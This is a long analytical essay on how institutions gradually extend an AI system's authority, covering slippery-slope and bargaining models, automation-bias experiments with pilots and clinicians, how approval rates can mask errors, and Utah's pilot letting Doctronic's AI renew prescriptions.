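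One way reasonable steps can lead to an unreasonable result is by lowering the cost of later steps. Volokh's example is a city that puts cameras on lamp posts to deter crime. Once it has paid for the cameras, storing the footage and adding face recognition costs far less than building the whole surveillance system from nothing, so some voters who would have rejected the whole system as too expensive now accept the addition. Similarly, the hospital has to connect its AI system to the patient records before it can triage even minor injuries. After that, adding each new group of patients costs little. The low cost is a good reason to approve the next request, and it exists only because of the earlier approvals. *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, part of the article's serialisation on Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, advises decision-makers to ask how a proposal would change the cost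 of later ones.

Approvals can also change people's attitudes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* explains that people tend to infer from a rule's existence that the reasons behind it are probably sound. They may then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. Suppose the committee approved the system for adults with coughs and fevers because "the system is at least as accurate as our nurses". By the time the request for children arrives, that claim has become hospital policy, although nobody has tested whether it holds for children. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law article, argues that slippery slopes in law and policy work mainly through justifications, since actions in those fields usually need one. A committee could therefore ask what else its reason for an approval would justify.

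The remaining mechanism is that halfway positions can be hard to keep when they are difficult to administer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* gives the example of the US Supreme Court, which once came within one vote of abandoning the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity was so hard to apply. Rung 2 of the ladder, where a person signs off every action, is also hard to administer. Signing off takes more work as the system handles more cases, and that work becomes a reason to move to rung 4.

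This kind of reasoning does not show that a series of approvals must end badly, or that the first one was wrong. A hospital that lets a junior doctor take blood makes it more likely that she will one day run a ward. Each promotion makes the next one easier, and her colleagues infer from the last one that she is competent, but no sensible person objects to promotion on these grounds. Volokh himself thinks that people both assert and dismiss slippery-slope arguments too categorically. Such an argument holds only if the mechanisms are present in the particular case and the result is bad for some independent reason.

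One of his examples shows how hard it is to establish both. In 1993 Sandra Starr, vice chairwoman of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, said there was no slippery slope from its rules on cigarette machines to a total ban on smoking in public places. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* recounts that the commission later banned smoking in all places of public accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. But public opinion on smoking was changing in those years regardless of Princeton's rules on machines, and many residents were presumably glad of the ban.

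### Giving ground without making a mistake

Volokh's mechanisms mostly make people more willing to approve the next step. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models a more troubling series, in which each step leaves one side less able to refuse the next. Two states share a territory. In each period, the first proposes a new division, and the second either accepts it or goes to war. If they fight, one side wins outright, and the odds depend on how much land each held in the previous period. Giving up land therefore weakens the second state's position in the next period.

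Suppose that the whole territory yields 1 unit of value a year and that both states value each year 90 percent as much as the year before it, so owning all of it forever is worth 10. Each state holds half the land, its chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, and the second state would lose 1 unit by fighting. If the second state fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Now the first state demands one more percentage point of land. If the second state accepts, it gets 0.49 this year and can still fight next year with a 49 percent chance of winning. Fighting then would be worth 0.49 × 10 − 1 = 3.9 next year, or 3.51 today. Adding this year's 0.49 gives 4 again. Fighting now is no better than accepting, so the second state gives way.

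Next year the second state faces the same calculation with 49 percent of the land, and the year after that with 48. After about fifty rounds it has nothing left, even though it understood the whole process from the beginning and never miscalculated. In general, the first state can take a slice of *c*(1 − *δ*)² each time, where *c* is the second state's cost of fighting and *δ* is the weight both states put on the following year.

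If land had no effect on military strength, the first state could take ten percentage points at once, but no more after that. When land adds to strength, each demand is smaller, but the demands have no stopping point.

The link doesn't always have this effect. In Fearon's model, the outcome depends on how much a small gain in land improves the odds. If one percentage point of land shifts the odds by only half a point, the same numbers lead to a stable division of about 70 to 30. If it shifts them by more than a point, one side eventually takes everything or nearly everything. Fearon also found that if a small piece of land brings a sudden jump in strength, as a strategic height might, the state that holds it may prefer to fight at once rather than give it up.

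In the hospital's case, the two sides are the vendor and managers who want to extend the AI system's use, and the people who would have to run triage without it. The system itself is not a party, because it has no territorial ambitions. War corresponds to withdrawing the system, which would hurt everyone. Each extension lets the hospital reassign a few nurses and leaves the rest with less practice, so withdrawal becomes a little harder and the next refusal a little less credible. Unlike Fearon's states, the two sides also share an interest in good triage, so the model can't be used to predict what the hospital will do. It can still be used to identify what to measure, which is how much each extension weakens the hospital's ability to refuse the next one. If the effect is small, the series of extensions will tend to level off. An extension that would let the hospital close its night triage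 desk is like the strategic height, and deserves a separate decision even if it adds only 2 percent to the system's share.

### Learning by stages

Gradual approval lets institutions learn as they go, and this argument for it is stronger than any complaint about slippery slopes. Suppose that on the first day the hospital thinks there is an even chance that the system can handle 90 percent of triage well. Using it on that scale would be worth $1 million if it can and would cost $2 million if it can't. As a single proposal, the plan has an expected loss of $500,000, and the hospital should refuse it. But if a $50,000 trial would reveal whether the system can do the job, the hospital could run the trial and go ahead only after a good result. Starting the trial therefore has an expected gain of $450,000.

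If the trial goes well, the hospital ends up rightly accepting a state it would have been right to refuse on the first day. All five premises could hold along the way. The argument's conclusion can therefore be true of an institution that has done nothing wrong, and the fact that the hospital would have refused this state at the start doesn't prove that it made a mistake in reaching it.

The strength of this defence depends on what the hospital learns at each stage. A trial is informative only if it could have gone badly and the hospital would have stopped if it had. A committee learns little about how the system would handle chest pain from its success with minor injuries. Some of the drawbacks in premise 3 don't show up at any stage, because a hospital that goes a year without an outage learns nothing about how it would cope with one.

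The institution's aims may also have changed legitimately. The nurses may have found that they would much rather treat patients than sort them, or the limit of 50 may have reflected only unease about an unfamiliar machine. The hospital need not be bound by the views it held when it had the least experience. But Volokh's mechanism of altered attitudes also changes minds, and does so without new evidence. One way to tell these two kinds of change apart is to look at the reasons people now give. Staff who say "we compared its decisions on 4,000 children with those of a senior nurse" are citing new evidence, while staff who say "we already use it for adults" are citing only an earlier approval.

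### The price of refusing to start

Decision-makers who can see where a series of steps leads could refuse the first one. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) shows when they would do so and what they would give up. In one example, an elite rules an absolute monarchy but would prefer a constitutional one. A constitutional monarchy would put the middle class in charge, and the middle class would then introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least. The elite therefore keeps the absolute monarchy.

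Suppose absolute monarchy is worth 50 to the elite in each period, constitutional monarchy 60 and democracy 20. If the elite accepted constitutional monarchy, it would get 60 for one period and then 20 forever, because democracy would follow. The elite will refuse reform unless it cares very little about the future. The country remains an absolute monarchy, although the elite and the middle class would both have preferred a constitutional one.

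A hospital that turned down AI triage for minor injuries because it feared that AI would end up triaging chest pain would be making the same choice as the elite. It would avoid the outcome it feared, but it would also lose a useful intermediate step, and its patients would wait longer. The elite would not face this problem if the middle class could bind itself to stop at a constitutional monarchy. Volokh likewise treats constitutions as tools for making a first step safe enough to take. A limit that later committees cannot quietly ignore may therefore make an institution more willing to start using an AI system.

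### Telling earned trust from drift

A useful test is whether the institution, knowing what it knows now, would approve the AI system's total authority as a single proposal, and whether it could still refuse. Asking what it would have said on the first day is a poor test, because that faults the institution for changing its mind as it learned more.

| | It could still refuse | It could no longer refuse |
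|---|---|---|
| It would approve the total today | Earned trust | Dependence, perhaps on a good system |
| It would not approve the total today | Drift that it can correct | Drift that it is stuck with |

The single proposal has to start from the original baseline and include the costs that the separate requests left out. The institution should also compare it with smaller proposals. After five extensions, the hospital in the table of costs was $50,000 a year better off than at the start, so it would have approved all five together if the only alternative had been to approve none. But it would have been $120,000 better off if it had stopped at three. Tenenbaum and Raffman make the same point about the self-torturer, who would never pick the last setting if he had to choose once among all of them.

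Almost any hospital could switch off its system in principle, but it can still refuse in practice only if it could switch the system off soon enough to help and would be willing to accept the consequences. If the night triage desk has closed and hiring and training new staff would take two years, a committee that endorses the system is endorsing something it can't change, and we learn little from its approval.

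Being unable to refuse isn't always bad. Hospitals can't go back to working without electricity, and they would be foolish to want to. But a record of good decisions earns trust only while the decisions stay good, and an institution that can no longer withdraw its trust can do little if it learns that they have got worse. So a favourable answer to the first question is not enough to call the trust earned.

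The hospital at 90 percent could belong in any of the four boxes, and its six approval forms would look the same in each. The board would have to compare the whole transfer with how the hospital ran on the first day, and let the nurses run a few night shifts with the system switched off, to find out which box it belongs in.

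## How reviewers come to approve by habit

When the invented hospital's committee considered an extension, most of its evidence came from the nurses, who had reviewed the system's recommendations under the previous approval and accepted nearly all of them. The committee can learn much from that only if the nurses were still checking each case. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how often people stop checking and why, at first mainly with pilots and more recently with doctors.

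### Errors in a flight simulator

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of omission is missing a problem that the system failed to flag, as when a nurse overlooks the signs of a stroke because the system raised no alert. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when a nurse sends a patient home on the system's advice although the notes mention chest pain.

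Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the design. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They also had to press a button at each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid stayed silent at six events and gave wrong instructions at six other points.

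Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the six unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 percent of the time even though their instruments contradicted it, and only one student never followed a wrong instruction.

These students underestimated the aid. It announced 94 percent of events, but their average estimate was about 81 percent. Those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

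Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to go on.

People might follow a computer's wrong instruction because they see the contrary evidence but trust the computer more, or because they never look at the evidence. To test this, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which the computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show the other one failing, and told them how reliable each source was. On average, the students chose the more reliable source and showed no preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator mostly hadn't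 looked, though choosing on paper is easier than choosing while steering.

### Why people stop looking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and attributed the results mainly to how people allocate attention. Complacency, or inadequate monitoring of an automated system, appears when people have several tasks at once and shift their attention away from the one the machine seems to be handling. The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. It concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

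A reliable system gives people even less reason to check. Suppose a nurse needs four minutes to check a recommendation properly. If the system is wrong once in ten cases, she finds an error for every 40 minutes of checking. If it is wrong once in a hundred, each error takes her almost seven hours to find, and on many days she would miss nothing by not checking at all. The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model would also check less under these conditions, and up to a point that would be the right choice. But a nurse rarely learns when she has passed that point, because a wrong recommendation usually looks like a right one until somebody checks it.

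The effort of disagreeing also affects whether reviewers approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. A screen that takes one click to accept a recommendation but a written explanation to reject it therefore encourages agreement.

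Skitka's team tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. It made no difference to add a second person, order the students to verify every instruction, or display the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who were briefed on the two kinds of error followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after the ordinary training. The briefing didn't reduce omissions, perhaps because people have nothing to check when no instruction appears.

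*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment in which 175 students classified invented tissue samples, also found that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI system. So training can help, but Skitka's briefed students still followed more than 40 percent of the wrong instructions minutes after hearing about the danger.

Short experiments can't show how habits form over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for this in people who review code written by AI agents, and found that approvals rose while comments on the code fell by 28 percent. The paper argues that reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected as closely as before, so it favours habit. That doesn't follow, because justified trust also reduces checking, and better code leaves reviewers with less to comment on. The paper concedes that it can't fully rule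 out justified trust. Telling the two apart would require data on how many bad changes reviewers approved.

### Doctors who received wrong advice on purpose

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting some. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

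*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the strongest recent trial, tested advice that doctors were free to ignore. In the summer of 2025, researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians had access to the unchanged recommendations. The other half had access to a version in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors for three of the six cases.

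The first group scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment, with a 95 percent interval from 8 to 20. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Both groups got sound advice on three of the six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the other three, the loss on those was about 28 points. The course did not prevent this loss, but all the physicians had taken it, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

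*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. They reported less trust in the incorrect ones on average, but an approval log would not have shown this.

Other researchers have found much less bias. The pilot study contrasts its result with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice, and relied on it more when it was right. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals, apparently the same one, in which participants were less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice.

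In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they switched from the right side of a 25 percent threshold to the wrong side 38 times, about 7 percent, and from wrong to right 29 times. Time pressure did not much change the number of bad switches, but it seemed to make the errors larger. Outside medicine, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reported an automation bias rate of 9.0 percent among the US public and 3.9 percent among cadets at the West Point military academy.

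The results of these studies differ partly because they count differently. The students' 65 percent and the nurses' 50 percent are shares of the wrong recommendations, the figure a committee needs. The pathology study's 7 percent is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right. If the advice had been wrong in a fifth of them, the same 38 switches would mean that the experts followed about a third of the wrong advice. Those experts had also formed their own view before seeing the advice. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, notes that a person who reads the machine's recommendation before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it.

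Expertise seems to offer some protection, but not enough to rely on. The very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5 percent of cases when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0 percent when it didn't. Trainees relied on the system differently from fully trained clinicians.

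It is also unclear how much of this is specific to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. Nurses who spent all day approving a junior doctor's recommendations might lapse in much the same way.

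### What a high agreement rate can hide

Suppose a system's recommendations are right with probability *p*. Its reviewers accept every right recommendation, and they accept a wrong one with probability *b*. The agreement rate is then

*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*

where the second term is the share of cases in which reviewers let an error through. Very different situations can produce the same rate:

| | *p* | *b* | Agreement rate | Errors accepted per 100 cases | Correct final decisions |
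|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, weak review | 0.90 | 0.70 | 97% | 7 | 93% |
| Poor system, weaker review | 0.70 | 0.90 | 97% | 27 | 73% |

Reviewers override three recommendations in a hundred in both rows. The rows could describe the same hospital two years apart. If the system took on harder patients while the nurses checked less, the number of bad decisions could almost quadruple without changing the override rate on the committee's form.

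When *b* is high, the agreement rate hardly depends on the system. With *b* fixed at 0.9, a fall in *p* from 0.90 to 0.70 lowers agreement only from 99 to 97 percent. But a rise in *b* raises the rate even if the system hasn't changed, so a committee can mistake growing inattention for improvement. If it then approves another extension, the nurses have more cases and less time for each, *b* rises again, and the next request may come with an even higher agreement rate.

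The value of *b* can also rise while reviewers stay as attentive as before. Ghanem points out that some cases are hard for both the system and its reviewer, so they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose a system makes 80 obvious errors a month, of which reviewers accept 10 percent, and 20 subtle ones, of which they accept 80 percent. They accept 24 of the 100 errors. An update then removes 70 of the obvious errors. Reviewers now accept 17 of the remaining 30, so *b* has risen from 24 to 57 percent. Patients are better off, but sign-off now provides much less protection against the errors that remain.

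In the extreme case, a reviewer approves everything. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of two graders who pass all work, good or bad, and so agree 100 percent of the time. Jarmak also shows how hard it is to measure *b* from ordinary cases. If 20 cases in 1,000 contain a defect, a representative sample of 100 contains two, and missing one lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

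What an institution counts as agreement also matters. A reviewer may approve a recommendation after rewriting half of it, so her approval shows only that the work went ahead. If she approves it unchanged, either she found nothing to change or she didn't look. To know whether the outcome was correct, the institution needs evidence other than her signature, such as what happened to the patient. The rates of approval, unchanged approval and correct outcomes can differ widely. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Sabouri and colleagues in which software developers might easily accept an AI system's suggestions at first but ended up keeping only 52 percent of them.

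Readers of a published agreement figure, such as those from Utah's programme for AI prescribing, therefore have to ask what it measures. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that hospitals record the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision. Hospitals could then count how often the AI's advice turned a right decision into a wrong one and how often it helped.

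### Good results that depend on the reviewers

A committee that distrusts agreement rates might judge the system by the final decisions instead. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, shows how this can mislead in the other direction. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the system's errors and correct them, the share of correct final decisions is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*

where *c* is the same as 1 − *b*. In the paper's main example, the system is right 66.7 percent of the time and reviewers catch 70 percent of its errors, so 90 percent of the final output is correct. Anyone who judged the system by that output would overrate it by 35 percent. Azevedo calls this "masking".

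Diligent reviewers can completely hide a decline in an AI system's accuracy. Suppose the hospital's system slips from 90 percent right to 80 percent, and the nurses, noticing more mistakes, go from catching 50 percent of them to catching 75 percent. The final decisions are 95 percent correct before and after. The committee might take this steady record as proof that the system no longer needs sign-off. If it moved the system to rung 4, where nurses check only a sample afterwards, the share of correct decisions would drop towards 80 percent, because nurses would no longer correct most of the mistakes beforehand.

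In Azevedo's simulations, a policy that relied only on corrected results gave the system 36 percent too much authority. Because these are simulations that assume a fixed catch rate, the figure does not forecast what would happen in a real workplace. But the danger that corrections will mask the system's errors follows from the formula alone.

An institution can avoid this problem by using both figures. If reviewers override only real errors and correct them properly, *p* equals the share of correct final decisions minus the share of recommendations they overrode. That gives 93 − 3 = 90 percent for the first row of the table and 73 − 3 = 70 percent for the second, although the agreement rate is the same in both. To do this, the institution has to find out whether the recommendations its reviewers approved were correct. A hospital may learn of a missed heart attack within days, but it may never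 hear what happened to a patient who went elsewhere. Azevedo recommends logging results before and after correction, and basing the system's authority on the results before correction.

### Rules that require a human reviewer

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee the algorithms' decisions. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, for reasons like those in the experiments above. In his view, the policies then do harm by legitimising algorithms that would otherwise face objections, without fixing their faults, and by letting vendors and agencies avoid accountability. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight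 works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it.

The sign-off requirement can reassure a committee each time it considers extending the system. Members who hesitated to include children or patients with chest pain could tell themselves that a nurse would still approve every decision. If the nurses have stopped checking, the committee has approved the extension partly because of a safeguard that no longer works.

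When something goes wrong, the nurse may take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the people nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, although they had little control over it. She compared them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people blamed on the operators. A light in the control room had gone out when the plant sent a valve the signal to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed, but it was stuck open.

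The person with formal authority then still takes the blame, even though real authority has moved elsewhere. This is unfair to the nurse and distorts the evidence for the next approval. If an inquiry finds her careless, the hospital retrains her, and the system's record doesn't show the failure.

### When weak review is still worth having

A reviewer who misses most errors still catches some. In both rows of the table, nurses stop three bad decisions for every hundred patients, or 1,500 a year in a department that sees 50,000. Abolishing sign-off because it works badly would let all of them through.

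*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, offers some clinical evidence that reviewers can catch a model's errors. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up details, in 6.5 percent of responses from a language model called AMIE. The trial found that cardiologists overseeing the model identified most of its hallucinations, and that doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. Doctors in a trial are probably more alert than doctors who have reviewed a model's output for years, so review may work less well in routine practice.

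Green could accept all of this. The reply is about whether adding a reviewer to a given system improves decisions, while his objection is about what institutions allow because there is a reviewer. Suppose the hospital would let a system act alone only if it was right 95 percent of the time, but would accept 90 percent with a nurse signing off. If the nurse lets 70 percent of errors through, seven bad decisions in every hundred reach patients, compared with the five the hospital would have tolerated without a reviewer.

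Whether weak review helps therefore depends on how much extra authority the institution grants because of it. The committee could plant some wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the nurses catch. If they catch 30 percent, and the system is right 90 percent of the time, sign-off raises the share of correct decisions to 93 percent. The committee should approve the extension only if it would accept that level of accuracy.

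## From clinical advice to prescribing without a doctor

Since the 1970s, hospitals have used clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient. For most of that time it stayed on rung 1 of the ladder, and doctors were free to ignore it. In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system would renew patients' prescriptions, under a plan that would eventually let it do so before any doctor reviewed the case.

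### Software that spread without taking control

One common kind of decision support shows an alert when a doctor orders a drug that may be unsafe, for instance because it may interact with another one. In a 2006 review of research on these alerts, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of them. Overriding them is often sensible, because many alerts don't matter for the patient in question. A hospital can therefore install such a system on every ward while giving it very little authority.

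Computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious spots on mammograms, had a similar history. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998, and a few years later Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying extra for it. Radiologists were soon using it on most screening mammograms. In a 2015 study, Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3 percent of cancers with the software and 87.3 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the number of clinics using a system is a poor guide to how many decisions depend on it and whether it helps.

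### Advice that a clinician can check

Since 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act has exempted some advisory software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work with medical information such as patient records or treatment guidelines, and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must make its recommendations to a health professional and let her review the basis for them independently, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that fails any of these conditions may need FDA clearance.

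Under the FDA's 2022 guidance on these conditions, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally fell outside the exemption. In guidance revised in January 2026, the agency said it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

This change is reasonable because padding a list with inferior treatments helps nobody. But a doctor who sees three options has to choose among them, whereas she can accept a single one without thinking. Some authority may therefore shift to the software even though it stays on rung 1. The exemption depends on the clinician being able to review the basis for the advice, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that she often won't review it.

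The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, so it would be hard to apply to a system that interviews patients and renews their prescriptions itself. But AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah.

### An extension tested in a randomised trial

The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden is an example of good evidence for extending an AI system's authority. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system decided which women got a second reader. The system scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the system's marks to help them.

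The AI-supported group had 44 percent fewer readings, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have harmed anyone. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and include cancers the screening missed.

They published those results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and the upper limit of 1.18 met that test. The trial gives strong grounds for thinking the extension was safe with that system and those radiologists, but it doesn't establish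 that AI support reduces interval cancers.

The trial also used the right baseline, which was screening as it was before the AI system arrived. It provides no direct evidence for the obvious next step, in which no radiologist reads the low-risk mammograms. If a later trial tested that step against AI-supported screening and again allowed a 20 percent increase in interval cancers, the two allowances together would permit 44 percent more than under the original procedure. Medical statisticians worry about this kind of accumulation, which they call biocreep.

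### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

The company Doctronic sells video visits with doctors and runs a chatbot that answers health questions. The Utah Department of Commerce announced in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), a news release of 6 January, that the company's AI would be the first to legally prescribe routine refills. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend rules for a company for a limited time to see how a product performs. For Doctronic, it suspended enforcement of rules that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals.

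Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks her prescription records, asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health, and decides whether to renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. The list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, from vitamin supplements to blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances.

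The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10 percent of renewals, once a month |

Phase one is rung 2 of the ladder. Phases two and three are both forms of rung 4, because the pharmacy receives the prescription before a doctor sees the case.

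Two other accounts conflict with the agreement on when sampling starts. Under the agreement, doctors review every decision in phase two, and sampling starts only in phase three. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says doctors check the first 250 renewals of each drug class and then about 10 percent of the rest. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also puts 10 percent sampling in phase two.

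The 250 figure has two versions because the terms changed. The signed agreement used a total of 250 patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later amended this, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so that each group of medications moves to phase two only after 250 prescriptions within that group and the office's approval.

The amendment was a clear improvement. Under the original count, 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would have averaged 1.3 per drug, and the system could have qualified to renew blood thinners without prior review mostly because of its record with blood pressure pills. If the office uses the nine drug classes in the agreement's list as its groups, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches phase two. The class with the blood thinners has only five drugs, so doctors would see an average of 50 prescriptions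 for each.

Even 250 cases can be too few to reveal an uncommon danger. If one renewal in a hundred in some group were seriously wrong, there would be an 8 percent chance of seeing no such error in 250. If the rate were one in a thousand, the chance would be 78 percent. Phase two would probably catch more of these errors, but only after the pharmacy had received the prescription.

### Whose name is on the prescription, and who can change the terms

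Every refill carries a licensed doctor's name, even when the system sends it without prior review. In its answers to the public, the office describes this doctor as accountable and says that the licensing standards for professionals are unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement. Patients can still sue, but the state's licensing division promised not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor who merely serves as the named prescriber, relies on Doctronic's AI and has not dealt directly with the patient.

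In phase three, a doctor could have formal authority over thousands of prescriptions but see only a small sample of them. A doctor's name on a prescription would no longer be evidence that a doctor had made the decision, though this doesn't make the prescriptions unsafe.

The phases are easier to change than they seem. They are set out in Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement. The office's director can approve amendments to the proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division. A separate clause requires the parties to sign any modification of the agreement as a whole. The state's medical licensing board has no vote under either clause.

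The agreement names the measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. The state was more specific in a later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI refills psychiatric medication. The Utah Department of Commerce lists an agreement rate above 98 percent for Legion's first 250 requests and above 99 percent for the next 1,000.

The state had enough evidence to approve phase one, since a doctor was going to approve every renewal and the state only had to justify a supervised trial. Its main evidence about the AI was a company study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these data impressed the state. They had little to do with renewing long-term medication, where the danger is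 often that something has changed since the last prescription. The state didn't yet have evidence for phases two and three, although the agreement already described them.

### The licensing board asks the state to stop

The doctors and physician assistants on Utah's medical licensing board learned of the programme only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a recommendation to suspend it immediately, pending further discussion (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a clinical judgment about doses, side effects and new drug interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without that judgment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

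State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot at any time. Mainly, they argued that the pilot could continue because a licensed doctor was reviewing every refill, so the programme already met the normal standard of care.

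This was a good answer to whether patients were in danger in April, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the programme, because the plan is meant to remove that review. The state will need a different argument when it considers moving a group of drugs to phase two.

Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy applied the same reasoning to medical records. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full health record, or else arrange a free video visit with a doctor, before renewing a prescription. The office conceded that such records matter most for long-term conditions, but it recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to take one of these steps and record the reason if they decline.

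One of the office's reasons for the lenient rule was that doctors already reviewed every renewal in phase one. But the office didn't limit the rule to phase one, so it could stay in place after those reviews ended. Another reason was that the drug list excluded the medicines for which recent test results matter most. Yet the same memo called for current laboratory values before refills of three drugs that raise the risk of bleeding, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of a diuretic.

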